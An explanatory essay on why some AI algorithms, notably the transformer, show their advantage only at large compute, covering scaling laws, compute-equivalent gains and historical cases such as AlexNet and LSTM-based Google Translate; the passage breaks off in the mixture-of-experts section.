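# How Scale Makes Known Algorithms Useful: Compute, Experiments and the 2017 Transformer

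## Compute, algorithms and how gains are measured

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network's outputs fit some data. The quality of the result depends on the data, the amount of calculation used to adjust the numbers, and the algorithm. In this field, "algorithm" includes the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and even the choice between a bigger network and more data.

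Many better algorithms improve results by roughly the same factor on every machine, but others look useless or even harmful on a small machine and do far better than the alternatives on one a thousand times larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found part of this pattern in small language models trained at two sizes. Techniques associated with very large models made the smaller network worse and made little difference to the larger one. The best-known example of the full pattern is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all of today's language models use. Researchers who test such a method only on a small machine may wrongly discard it.

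### Calculation, data and loss

The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimal fractions. Compute is the number of FLOP that a task uses. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second.)

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Its loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a 5% chance would have a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

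A training run repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, then the computer calculates how changing each parameter would affect the loss (the gradient) and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that training a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, with two for the prediction and four for the gradient. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

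Such runs need accelerators, chips that do many arithmetic operations at once, most commonly GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The runs also need a framework, software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch that turns a researcher's description of a network into efficient code for the chips and computes the gradients automatically. The larger transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

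That last figure is training compute, the compute used in one complete run. A research group uses a good deal more, because most of its runs are trials that either test an idea on a small model or rehearse a big run. People in the industry call the rehearsals derisking runs. The compute used for trials is called experiment compute, and it excludes the final training runs of released models and the compute that serves users. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Not all of the rest was experiment compute, since it also covered work such as generating synthetic training data.

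### How an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

In *Transformer* (2017), Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, explained the design by asking how a network could determine which kind of bank is meant in the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river".

Before 2017 the usual tool was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and after each word updates its state, a list of numbers representing the words read so far. Early recurrent networks had trouble learning connections between words that were far apart. During training, the error signal travels backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the signal shrinks by a tenth at every step, less than 0.01% of it remains after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from words that far back.

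Long short-term memory, or LSTM, was the remedy of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*. They gave the network memory cells whose contents carry over from one step to the next with a weight of exactly 1, so that the error signal neither fades nor explodes on its way back. In their tests on artificial tasks the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Olah (2015), in *Understanding LSTM Networks*, compares the memory to a conveyor belt that runs through the whole sequence, with gates that control what goes on and comes off. A gate is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1. In the version that became standard, the update at step t is

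c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × n(t)

where c is the memory, n is the new candidate content, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new content enters. (The forget gate came after the 1997 paper.) An output gate then decides how much of the memory the rest of the network gets to use at that step. In the example sentence, some trace of "bank" has to ride along through "after", "crossing" and "the" before the LSTM can combine it with "river". No step can begin until the one before it has finished.

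A transformer has no running state. It relies on attention, an operation by which each position draws a weighted mix of information from the others. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of every word in the sentence, which gives one score per word. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new representation of "bank" is the average of all the values under those weights. If "river" has a weight of 0.7, then 70% of the mix comes from "river", in a single step and at any distance. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all positions together:

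Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the whole sentence's queries, keys and values, Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The 2017 design ran eight of these operations side by side in each layer, each with different learned queries, keys and values. It used six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. A weighted average does not depend on word order, so the design also added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

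Because language models have to predict what comes next, a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. "Bank" therefore cannot draw on "river", but every position from "river" onward can draw on both. During training the whole text already exists, so the computer can process all positions in parallel. When the trained model writes new text, it has to produce one token at a time.

### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

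Suppose a group trains the same design at a range of sizes and plots the loss of each model against its training compute. The points tend to lie close to a smooth curve, and a formula for that curve is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, A is a constant, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute C grows. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the loss above L∞ falls along a nearly straight line with slope −α.

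The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size, so exponents from papers that treated the floor differently cannot be compared directly. The line also may not stay straight beyond the largest model in the plot.

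Each point on a plot of loss against compute should show the lowest loss achievable with that compute, after a search over settings such as the learning rate and the split between parameters and tokens. Finding that loss is harder than it sounds, and it matters a lot when comparing two algorithms, because poor tuning can make a good algorithm look bad.

Loss is an awkward unit for such comparisons because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. On Kaplan's curve, lowering loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times the compute. Researchers therefore convert differences in performance into differences in compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named the result compute-equivalent gain. They wanted a single measure for improvements as different as giving a model a web browser and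 showing it a few solved examples.

The gain from a new training algorithm is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 300 units and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3. A gain of 1 means no difference, and a gain below 1 means the new method is worse.

The FLOP ratio depends on the old method and the target being compared. If the old method's loss levels off above the target, no amount of compute will reach it, and the ratio does not exist. The ratio also counts operations, not hours. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a way of running attention that saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. The ratio also leaves out part of the transformer's appeal in 2017, which was that it suited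 chips built for parallel work.

### Parallel curves and curves that fan apart

A plot can compare two algorithms by showing each one's loss above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves.

If the curves are parallel, the distance between them is the same everywhere and the gain is scale-invariant. In the earlier example, suppose a stricter loss target raises the compute the old method needs from 300 units to 30,000. With parallel curves, the new method needs 10,000 units and the gain is still 3. If the new method needs only 1,000, the gain has grown to 30, which means the curves diverge and the gain is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, not as a single number, and they found both patterns in their experiments. The LSTM and transformer curves diverged,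 while the curves for an early-style and a modern transformer were nearly parallel.

If the scaling curves of two methods are straight lines with different slopes, they cross at some level of compute. Below that level, the method with the steeper curve performs worse. A group that can only test below it will measure a gain of less than 1 and have good reason to drop the idea. The crossing may also be at so little compute that nobody works there, in which case small tests of the new method show only a modest gain.

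Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work in which filtering the training data helps at low compute but stops helping once compute is plentiful. However, "scale-dependent" usually refers to a gain that grows. The essay also explains that measuring a gain that changes with scale takes experiments at many sizes, including expensive large ones, whereas one experiment at any size is enough to measure a constant gain.

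Some authors use the terms "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" instead. Sanderson and colleagues apply them somewhat more loosely, according to the scale at which an algorithm brings most of its benefit. They class the mixture of experts, a network that holds many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of input, as compute-dependent, partly because it needs the memory and fast connections of a large installation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it but counted it as a twofold gain at every scale.

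### Three questions and the evidence on them

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study why some algorithms have advantages only at scale. Theory can show how such an advantage could arise, and the history of methods that became useful only years later, on faster computers, shows whether it has happened before. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train rival algorithms on the same data at several sizes, come closest to isolating the cause, but they are small. The largest transformers in the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, so all their conclusions about 2023 compute budgets are extrapolations. Statistical studies such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) use data from published models, including large ones, to try to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. However, Epoch AI points out that the training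 compute of many models is unknown, and that one common approach assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date.

A separate question is what hardware, software and trial runs the transformer's development needed. The evidence is historical and comes from the 2017 paper, its note on who did what, and Google's announcements from the same year. These documents are good evidence of what the team had, but much weaker evidence of what it could have done without.

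Untested ideas create demand for compute if small tests cannot settle what they are worth. A group with many plausible ideas then needs many large tests, and it will run out of machines before it has tried them all. Gundlach and colleagues also infer that limits on compute would hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Economic models make the argument precise, but their results depend on how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Spending figures and insider accounts from AI companies show the shortage in practice, though the insiders often have an interest in getting more compute. Forecasts of what would happen to algorithms if compute stopped growing are also relevant, but any weaknesses in their data and models affect the results.

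## Theory: why an advantage can grow with scale

Long before neural networks became useful, computer scientists knew that the better of two methods can depend on the size of the job. They explained it with growth rates. Statisticians have an explanation based on the amount of data, and work on scaling laws and on learning from rewards has added two more. These explanations don't compete, and one algorithm can benefit from several of them. (Parallel hardware also favoured the transformer, but a count of FLOP leaves that out.)

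### Overhead and growth rate

Multiplying two n × n matrices, or tables of numbers, by the standard method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, cut each block into four again, and save an eighth of the multiplications at every level. The total then grows as n^2.807, where the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

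Strassen's method pays for this with extra additions and more movement of data. Suppose the overhead makes each unit of its work c times as expensive. The two methods tie when

c × n^2.807 = n³, which gives n = c^5.19

This size is the crossover point. If c is 3, the crossover is near n = 300, and if c is 10, it is near n = 155,000. Roughly tripling the overhead makes the crossover size about 500 times larger because the two growth rates are so close. The advantage also grows slowly beyond the crossover. At ten times the crossover size, Strassen's method is only about 1.6 times faster. Programmers who use it usually switch back to the standard method once the blocks are small.

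Some algorithms, called galactic algorithms, have a better growth rate but so much overhead that they are faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use. The matrix multiplication algorithms that improved on Strassen's and reached exponents near 2.37 are examples, and a more extreme case appeared in October 2026.

The problem there was 3-SAT. Given n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each of which offers up to three conditions and needs at least one of them to hold, is there an assignment that satisfies every clause? Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by an internal Claude model, whose exponent grows more slowly than n.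 Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers both say their algorithms are not meant to be run. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculated that Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones at about 2^33858 clauses, then improved the method enough to lower that to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the parameters of OpenAI's main algorithm that it tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

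The formula itself explains much of the distance. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n. The best older algorithms for 3-SAT already manage about 0.39n, and the new formula does not get that low until n is around 2^550. Majdoddin, using a much more careful analysis, similarly concludes that the distance is structural and that better constants will not remove it. The crossover would come at a vastly smaller n if the exponent improved with a power of the problem's size rather than a power of its logarithm. The computer scientist Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret*, that the refutation was still theoretical but opened the possibility of much more efficient ways of computing.

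In all of these examples, scale means the size of the input, such as the number of rows in a matrix or variables in a formula. An algorithm can gain from larger inputs without gaining from more training compute, or the reverse. Full attention compares every pair of positions in a text, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention, a variant from 2019, compares each position with only about √n of the n positions. That means 32 times fewer comparisons on a text of 1,024 tokens, and 1,024 times fewer on a text of about a million. Sanderson and colleagues class sparse attention as compute-dependent because very long texts require a lot of compute. They also cite a finding that at around 32,000 tokens, denser attention is a better use of compute than a larger model with sparser attention. The advantage of sparse attention therefore grows with the length of the text,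 and it grows with training compute only to the extent that groups use more compute for longer texts.

Sanderson and colleagues explain the transformer itself by overhead. It has many attention layers, each with a quadratic cost, and in their view this makes it impractical at low compute and hides its benefit there. A count of operations supports only a small part of that. With the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used, the pairwise work of attention adds a fraction of roughly

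text length / (12 × width)

to the rest of the network's work, where width is how many numbers represent each position. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the surcharge is about a third in a network of width 256 and about 2% in one of width 4,096. So it does shrink as networks grow, but that can raise the compute-equivalent gain by a factor of only about 1.3, far less than the widening that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers. If overhead held back small transformers by much more than this, the cause lay in running time on real chips, or the explanation is something other than overhead.

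### Built-in assumptions and the amount of data

Every learning method builds in assumptions about the data before training. A straight-line fit assumes that equal steps in the input produce equal steps in the output. An LSTM assumes that a fixed-size memory can hold everything needed later. A transformer makes fewer assumptions of this kind and has to learn from examples which positions matter.

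Statisticians describe the trade-off by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the part no method can predict. Bias is the error that would remain after fitting the method many times, each time on fresh data, and averaging the predictions. It comes from wrong assumptions, and more data does not remove it. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to the next. It is large when a flexible method has few examples, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

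Take two methods of fitting a curve, one with 2 adjustable coefficients and one with 50. For ordinary linear fitting, with noise of size 1, the variance is about the number of coefficients divided by the number of examples, n. Suppose the true curve is one that the 50-coefficient method can represent exactly, while the 2-coefficient method is left with a squared bias of 0.10. Leaving out the noise, the errors are

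rigid method: 0.10 + 2/n

flexible method: 50/n

With 100 examples, the rigid method does much better, at 0.12 against 0.50. The two tie at 480 examples. With 10,000 examples, the rigid method has leveled off just above 0.10, while the flexible one is at 0.005. A researcher who had only 100 examples would have concluded, correctly for that amount of data, that the flexible method was four times worse.

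In the same example, the gain, measured in data, can also grow without limit. To reach an error of 0.101, the rigid method needs 2,000 examples and the flexible one about 495, a gain of about 4. To reach 0.1001, the rigid method needs 20,000 examples and the flexible one about 500, a gain of about 40. The rigid method cannot reach an error of 0.10 or below with any number of examples.

A correct assumption gives the same proportional gain at every scale. If the true curve were a straight line, the rigid method would have no bias and an error of 2/n, and it would need 1/25 as many examples as the flexible method to reach any given error. So "fewer assumptions win at scale" is too strong as a general rule. The transformer keeps some assumptions, such as that the same learned operations should apply at every position, and nobody has found that these become harmful with more data.

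An LSTM's memory has a fixed size, so it has to discard information as a text gets longer, and it will sometimes discard something that matters later. This looks like a source of bias. A transformer has to learn from examples that nearby words usually matter more than distant ones, which looks like a source of variance. This explanation is plausible, but it predicts only the direction of the effect, because the p/n formula is for linear fitting and large neural networks often generalize better than their number of parameters would suggest.

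### A steeper scaling law

With scaling laws, the growth of a gain can be written down exactly. Assume that both methods have the same floor L∞, and call the loss above it the reducible loss. For the old method it is aC^(−α) and for the new one bC^(−β), where a and b are constants. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain f(C) so that the new method, with compute C/f(C), matches the old method with compute C. That means

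a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

Multiply both sides by (C/f)^β and by C^α, and divide by a:

(C/f)^β = (b/a) × C^α

Then take the power 1/β of both sides and solve for f:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The constants a and b set the level of the gain, but only the two exponents determine whether it changes with C. If β is larger than α, the power of C is positive and the gain grows as C increases. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and a method that looks good in small tests eventually becomes worse than the alternative.

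As an illustration, let α be 0.06 and β be 0.10. The power of C is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Suppose all three kinds of method start with a gain of 8 at 10^16 FLOP:

| Exponents (old, new) | Gain at 10^16 FLOP | 10^17 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.10 | 8 | 20 | 50 | 127 |
| 0.10, 0.10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
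| 0.10, 0.08 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

A group that tested only at 10^16 FLOP could not tell these three apart. With less compute, the gain in the top row falls, reaching 1 at the crossover point of about 5.5 × 10^13 FLOP.

In this formula, C is the old method's compute. At the right-hand end of the top row, the old method uses 10^19 FLOP and the new one only about 8 × 10^16. If the axis shows the new method's compute instead, the gain from the same two curves grows by a factor of 4.6 per tenfold increase in compute, rather than 2.5. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing growth rates from two papers needs to know which axis each used.

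Small errors in the exponents also cause large errors in the estimated gain at large scale. If the old method's exponent is 0.055 instead of 0.06, the gain at 10^22 FLOP is about 4,000. If it is 0.065, the gain is about 1,000.

A gain can also grow with scale in a way that this formula doesn't describe. Gundlach and colleagues analyse one example, a change in how researchers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule puts most of any extra compute into a bigger network, so ten times the compute means about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

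Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a group would waste by following the older rule. Within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the two rules give nearly the same results. Beyond that range, the older rule gives networks increasingly too little data, and the gain from switching rises to a factor of about 3.7 at the compute budgets of 2023. It stays below 10 across much of the range in current use. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule and then switched to the Chinchilla law. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

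The faulty rule worked well at the scale of the 2020 experiments that produced it. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of those experiments, to parameters that the count left out, and to a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

### When learning needs a first success

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. In common versions for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. If all attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

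With success rate p and 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16

When p is 0.01%, this is 0.16%. When p is 10%, it is 81%. In a batch of 1,000 problems, the weaker model would get something to learn from on one or two, and the stronger model on more than 800. Both use the same algorithm and the same compute per attempt. They differ in starting ability, which depends largely on the compute used in their earlier training.

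The chance of success in this formula rises smoothly with p. When p is small, it is close to 16p, so doubling p roughly doubles the number of useful problems. Improvement can look abrupt on tasks with many steps. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task 0.01% of the time. Doubling the per-step rate to 80% raises the completion rate to 11%, about a thousandfold increase. A researcher who measures only completed tasks therefore sees a method go from useless to effective.

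Each success then raises p, which leads to more successes to learn from. Learning also nearly stops when p is close to 1. A model that solves a problem 99.9% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in more than 98% of groups, and those groups have no differences to learn from either.

Researchers can move this threshold by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit for intermediate steps, showing the model worked solutions, or allowing more attempts. With p at 0.01%, a model needs 10,000 attempts on average for one success, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. A failed test on a small model therefore shows only that the method doesn't work with that model, those problems and that number of attempts. Experiments with reinforcement learning at different scales have to separate the effects of these three factors.

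### Whether architecture can change the exponent

In the derivation, the gain grows with scale only if β is larger than α. Researchers disagree about whether changing the architecture can make it larger. If the data alone determines the exponent, any gain from a better architecture is the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the evidence for the view that data determines the scaling exponent. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) saw little change in exponents between architectures. Theoretical work by Michaud and colleagues (2023) and Bahri and colleagues (2024) traces scaling behaviour mainly to properties of the data.

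The idea of Michaud and colleagues is simple enough to derive. Suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, and that the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network learns the most common skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k above n ≈ n^(−α) / α

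If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total, and the loss falls as a power law with exponent α, which describes how quickly skills become rare in human text. An architecture that stores each skill in half the space needs half the parameters to reach any given loss, so the gain is a factor of 2 at every scale and the slope does not change.

Bahri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through geometry. They treat the training examples as points scattered over a surface with d dimensions, with the network filling in the gaps. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points, which is 4 times as many in 2 dimensions but about a million times as many in 20. The error therefore falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions. Here too, the exponent does not depend on the architecture, provided that the network can follow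 the surface smoothly between the points.

Both arguments rest on a condition that a real architecture may not meet. In the skills model, suppose that rarer skills take up more space in an LSTM, perhaps because they involve words that are further apart, and that the k-th skill needs space proportional to √k. Learning n skills then takes space proportional to n^1.5, and the exponent drops from α to two-thirds of α. A transformer that used the same amount of space for every skill would keep the full α. In the geometric picture, suppose the right answer depends on only 4 of the 20 dimensions. A network that can discover which 4 needs 16 times as many points to halve the distance, while one that can't needs about a million times as many. In both theories, the exponent depends on how a network is able to use the data, so two networks can have very different exponents on the same data.

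The experiments on the two sides also measured different things. Hestness and colleagues worked before transformers were in wide use, and for language they compared LSTMs with another kind of recurrent network. Bansal and colleagues included a hybrid of transformer and LSTM in their work on translation, so their result is harder to reconcile with the view that exponents depend on architecture. But they plotted loss against the number of training examples, not compute. Two designs can improve equally fast with more data while one needs ever more parameters to make use of the data, and the difference would then appear only in the compute exponent.

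However, Gundlach and colleagues found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs on text, and they cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found the same for speech. The early-style and modern transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested had nearly parallel curves, so perhaps only a few changes of architecture affect the exponent.

Even a clear difference in measured slope could come from a difference in floors. To fit their exponents, Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same floor, a loss of 1.9, from the LSTM and transformer curves. If there are patterns an LSTM can never learn, its true floor is higher. Suppose its true floor is 0.5 higher, its real exponent is 0.10, and its loss starts 2.0 above that floor. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the fitted exponent would be about 0.074, and the curve would look shallower only because the assumed floor was too low. Either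 explanation favours the transformer for a company choosing an architecture, but they lead to very different extrapolations. If the exponents differ, the gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas if the floors differ, it grows faster and faster until the LSTM can't reach the target loss at all.

The most recent theoretical work complicates the data-centred view but does not overturn it. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, data with no built-in power law, and still obtained scaling laws. This is evidence against the idea that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data, as it does in the skills model. When they replaced natural language with progressively simpler imitations, the exponents changed steadily, so the data clearly affects the slope. This experiment used transformers, so it does not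 show how an LSTM's exponent would change on the same texts.

### Why theory cannot locate a crossover

For two straight scaling curves, the crossover is at

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

The crossover is harder to predict when the exponents are closer together, because an error in the ratio b/a then moves it further. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.10, the power is 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or 25, so a 1% error in the ratio moves the crossover by 28% and a 10% error moves it elevenfold. With exponents of 0.09 and 0.10, the power is 100, and a 10% error moves the crossover by a factor of about 14,000.

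The theories of scaling exponents do not supply a and b. Those constants depend on the tokens, the learning rate, the starting values of the parameters and many other choices, and a few weeks of tuning can change a loss by several percent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that untried settings could narrow the gaps they measured, or even change the scaling relationship. The bias-variance calculation also needs a number that the theory does not supply, the size of the bias, which a researcher can learn only by training on enough data for the bias to show. For reinforcement learning, the missing number is the success rate of a model that may not exist yet. Researchers can get these numbers only from training runs, and the crossing may occur at a scale that a research group cannot afford.

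## Historical cases: methods that waited for computers

Some methods that did poorly on the computers of their day became standard once machines were far faster. It took convolutional networks, which recognize images, 23 years to achieve their great success, LSTMs 19 years to be used in Google Translate, and the mixture of experts 26 years to be revived. Faster computers were only part of the change, since datasets had also grown, researchers had found new training tricks, and software had become much better.

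### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient in a network with several layers. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus. Several people discovered it independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of adjustable numbers at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image. By 1989 Yann LeCun was using backpropagation to train such networks to read handwritten digits.

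Neural networks still couldn't consistently beat other learning methods. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, explains that they lacked training data and computing power until about 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network in the annual ImageNet contest. The network, later named AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. It trained for five to six days on two 3 GB GTX 580 graphics cards in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom.

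The contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program's answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. According to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

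The layer sizes in the paper imply about 0.7 billion multiplications, and as many additions, to classify one image. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image, and the network went through the training images about 90 times. Training therefore took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, a fiftieth of what the larger 2017 transformer used. A workstation of the late 1980s, at about a million operations per second, would have needed 15,000 years to do the same training.

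Events just before 2012 help separate the effects of compute and data. A Stanford group under Fei-Fei Li completed ImageNet in 2009, but the best systems made only marginal progress in the first two years of the ImageNet contest, so the data alone was not enough for a large improvement. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland, trained on GPUs and won four other image contests. Those contests used smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that the wins did not change the field. Convolutional networks may have needed GPUs to beat rival methods and ImageNet to convince other researchers.

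AlexNet's tricks are harder to separate from compute, because some reduced the amount needed for training and others increased it. Rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged, reduced it. In a test on a smaller network, they reached a given training error in a sixth of the steps that the usual units needed. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, a training run with the older units would have taken about a month instead of five and a half days. Krizhevsky spent roughly a year repeatedly adjusting and retraining the network. In a year, one machine can complete about 66 of the shorter runs but only 11 of the longer ones.

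Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. It switches off a random half of the units in a layer at every step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Without it, the network fitted the training images too closely and did worse on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random crops and mirror images, and write that without these they would have had to use a much smaller network. Krizhevsky wrote the training code by hand for NVIDIA's GPUs, using CUDA, the programming system NVIDIA released in 2007.

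### LSTMs in Google Translate

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM only on artificial data. In September 2016 Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* announced that an LSTM system now handled all of Google Translate's Chinese-to-English work, about 18 million translations a day. It replaced a phrase-based system, which built translations from a large statistical table of phrases.

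*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes two stacks of eight LSTM layers, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation, with an attention mechanism between them. A basic English-to-French model took about six days to train on 96 NVIDIA K80 GPUs.

"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" is best known for reporting a 60% reduction in translation errors, a figure based on quality ratings rather than a count of mistakes. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences for each pair of languages from 0 to 6. For English to French, the old system averaged 4.93, the new one 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 64% of the gap between the old system and people. The figures for the other languages were calculated the same way. The raters saw isolated and fairly simple sentences, so the scores are weak evidence of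 how well the system translates longer texts.

Google needed compute to run the system as well as to train it. Translating a test set of about 6,000 sentences took 1,322 seconds on a machine's CPUs, 3,028 seconds with a GPU and 384 seconds with one of Google's TPUs. The GPU was slowest partly because each step of generating a translation required moving data between it and the rest of the machine.

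Google's system needed changes to the network as well as more compute. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Wu and colleagues got past this limit with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, giving the error signal a more direct path back during training. They also split rare words into pieces. On a public English-to-French test, measured by overlap with human translations (higher is better), an earlier six-layer LSTM had scored 31.5 and a phrase-based system 37.0. Google's LSTM scored 37.90 with whole words and 38.95 with word pieces, so word pieces accounted for just over half of its lead over the phrase-based system.

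How much the data contributed is less clear. Google's own collections of translated text were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones, but Wu and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of the extra data. Software had improved. The team used TensorFlow, whereas Google's 2014 translation models had needed custom software, according to the company's slides for an invited talk (Google, 2017).

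The GPUs also limited the design. The team wanted to run each copy of the model on eight GPUs at once, with each layer on its own GPU and starting before the layer below had finished. This doesn't work if layers process the sentence in both directions, because both passes must finish before the next layer can start. The team therefore made only the bottom layer bidirectional. The transformer removed this conflict a year later by dropping recurrence.

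### The mixture of experts

*Adaptive mixtures of local experts*, by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton, dates from 1991, and Jordan and Jacobs published a version with several levels in 1994, according to the bibliography of *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022). The idea is to train several small networks, the experts, together with a gate that decides how much weight each one gets for a given input x:

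y = G₁(x) × E₁(x) + G₂(x) × E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x) × Eₙ(x)

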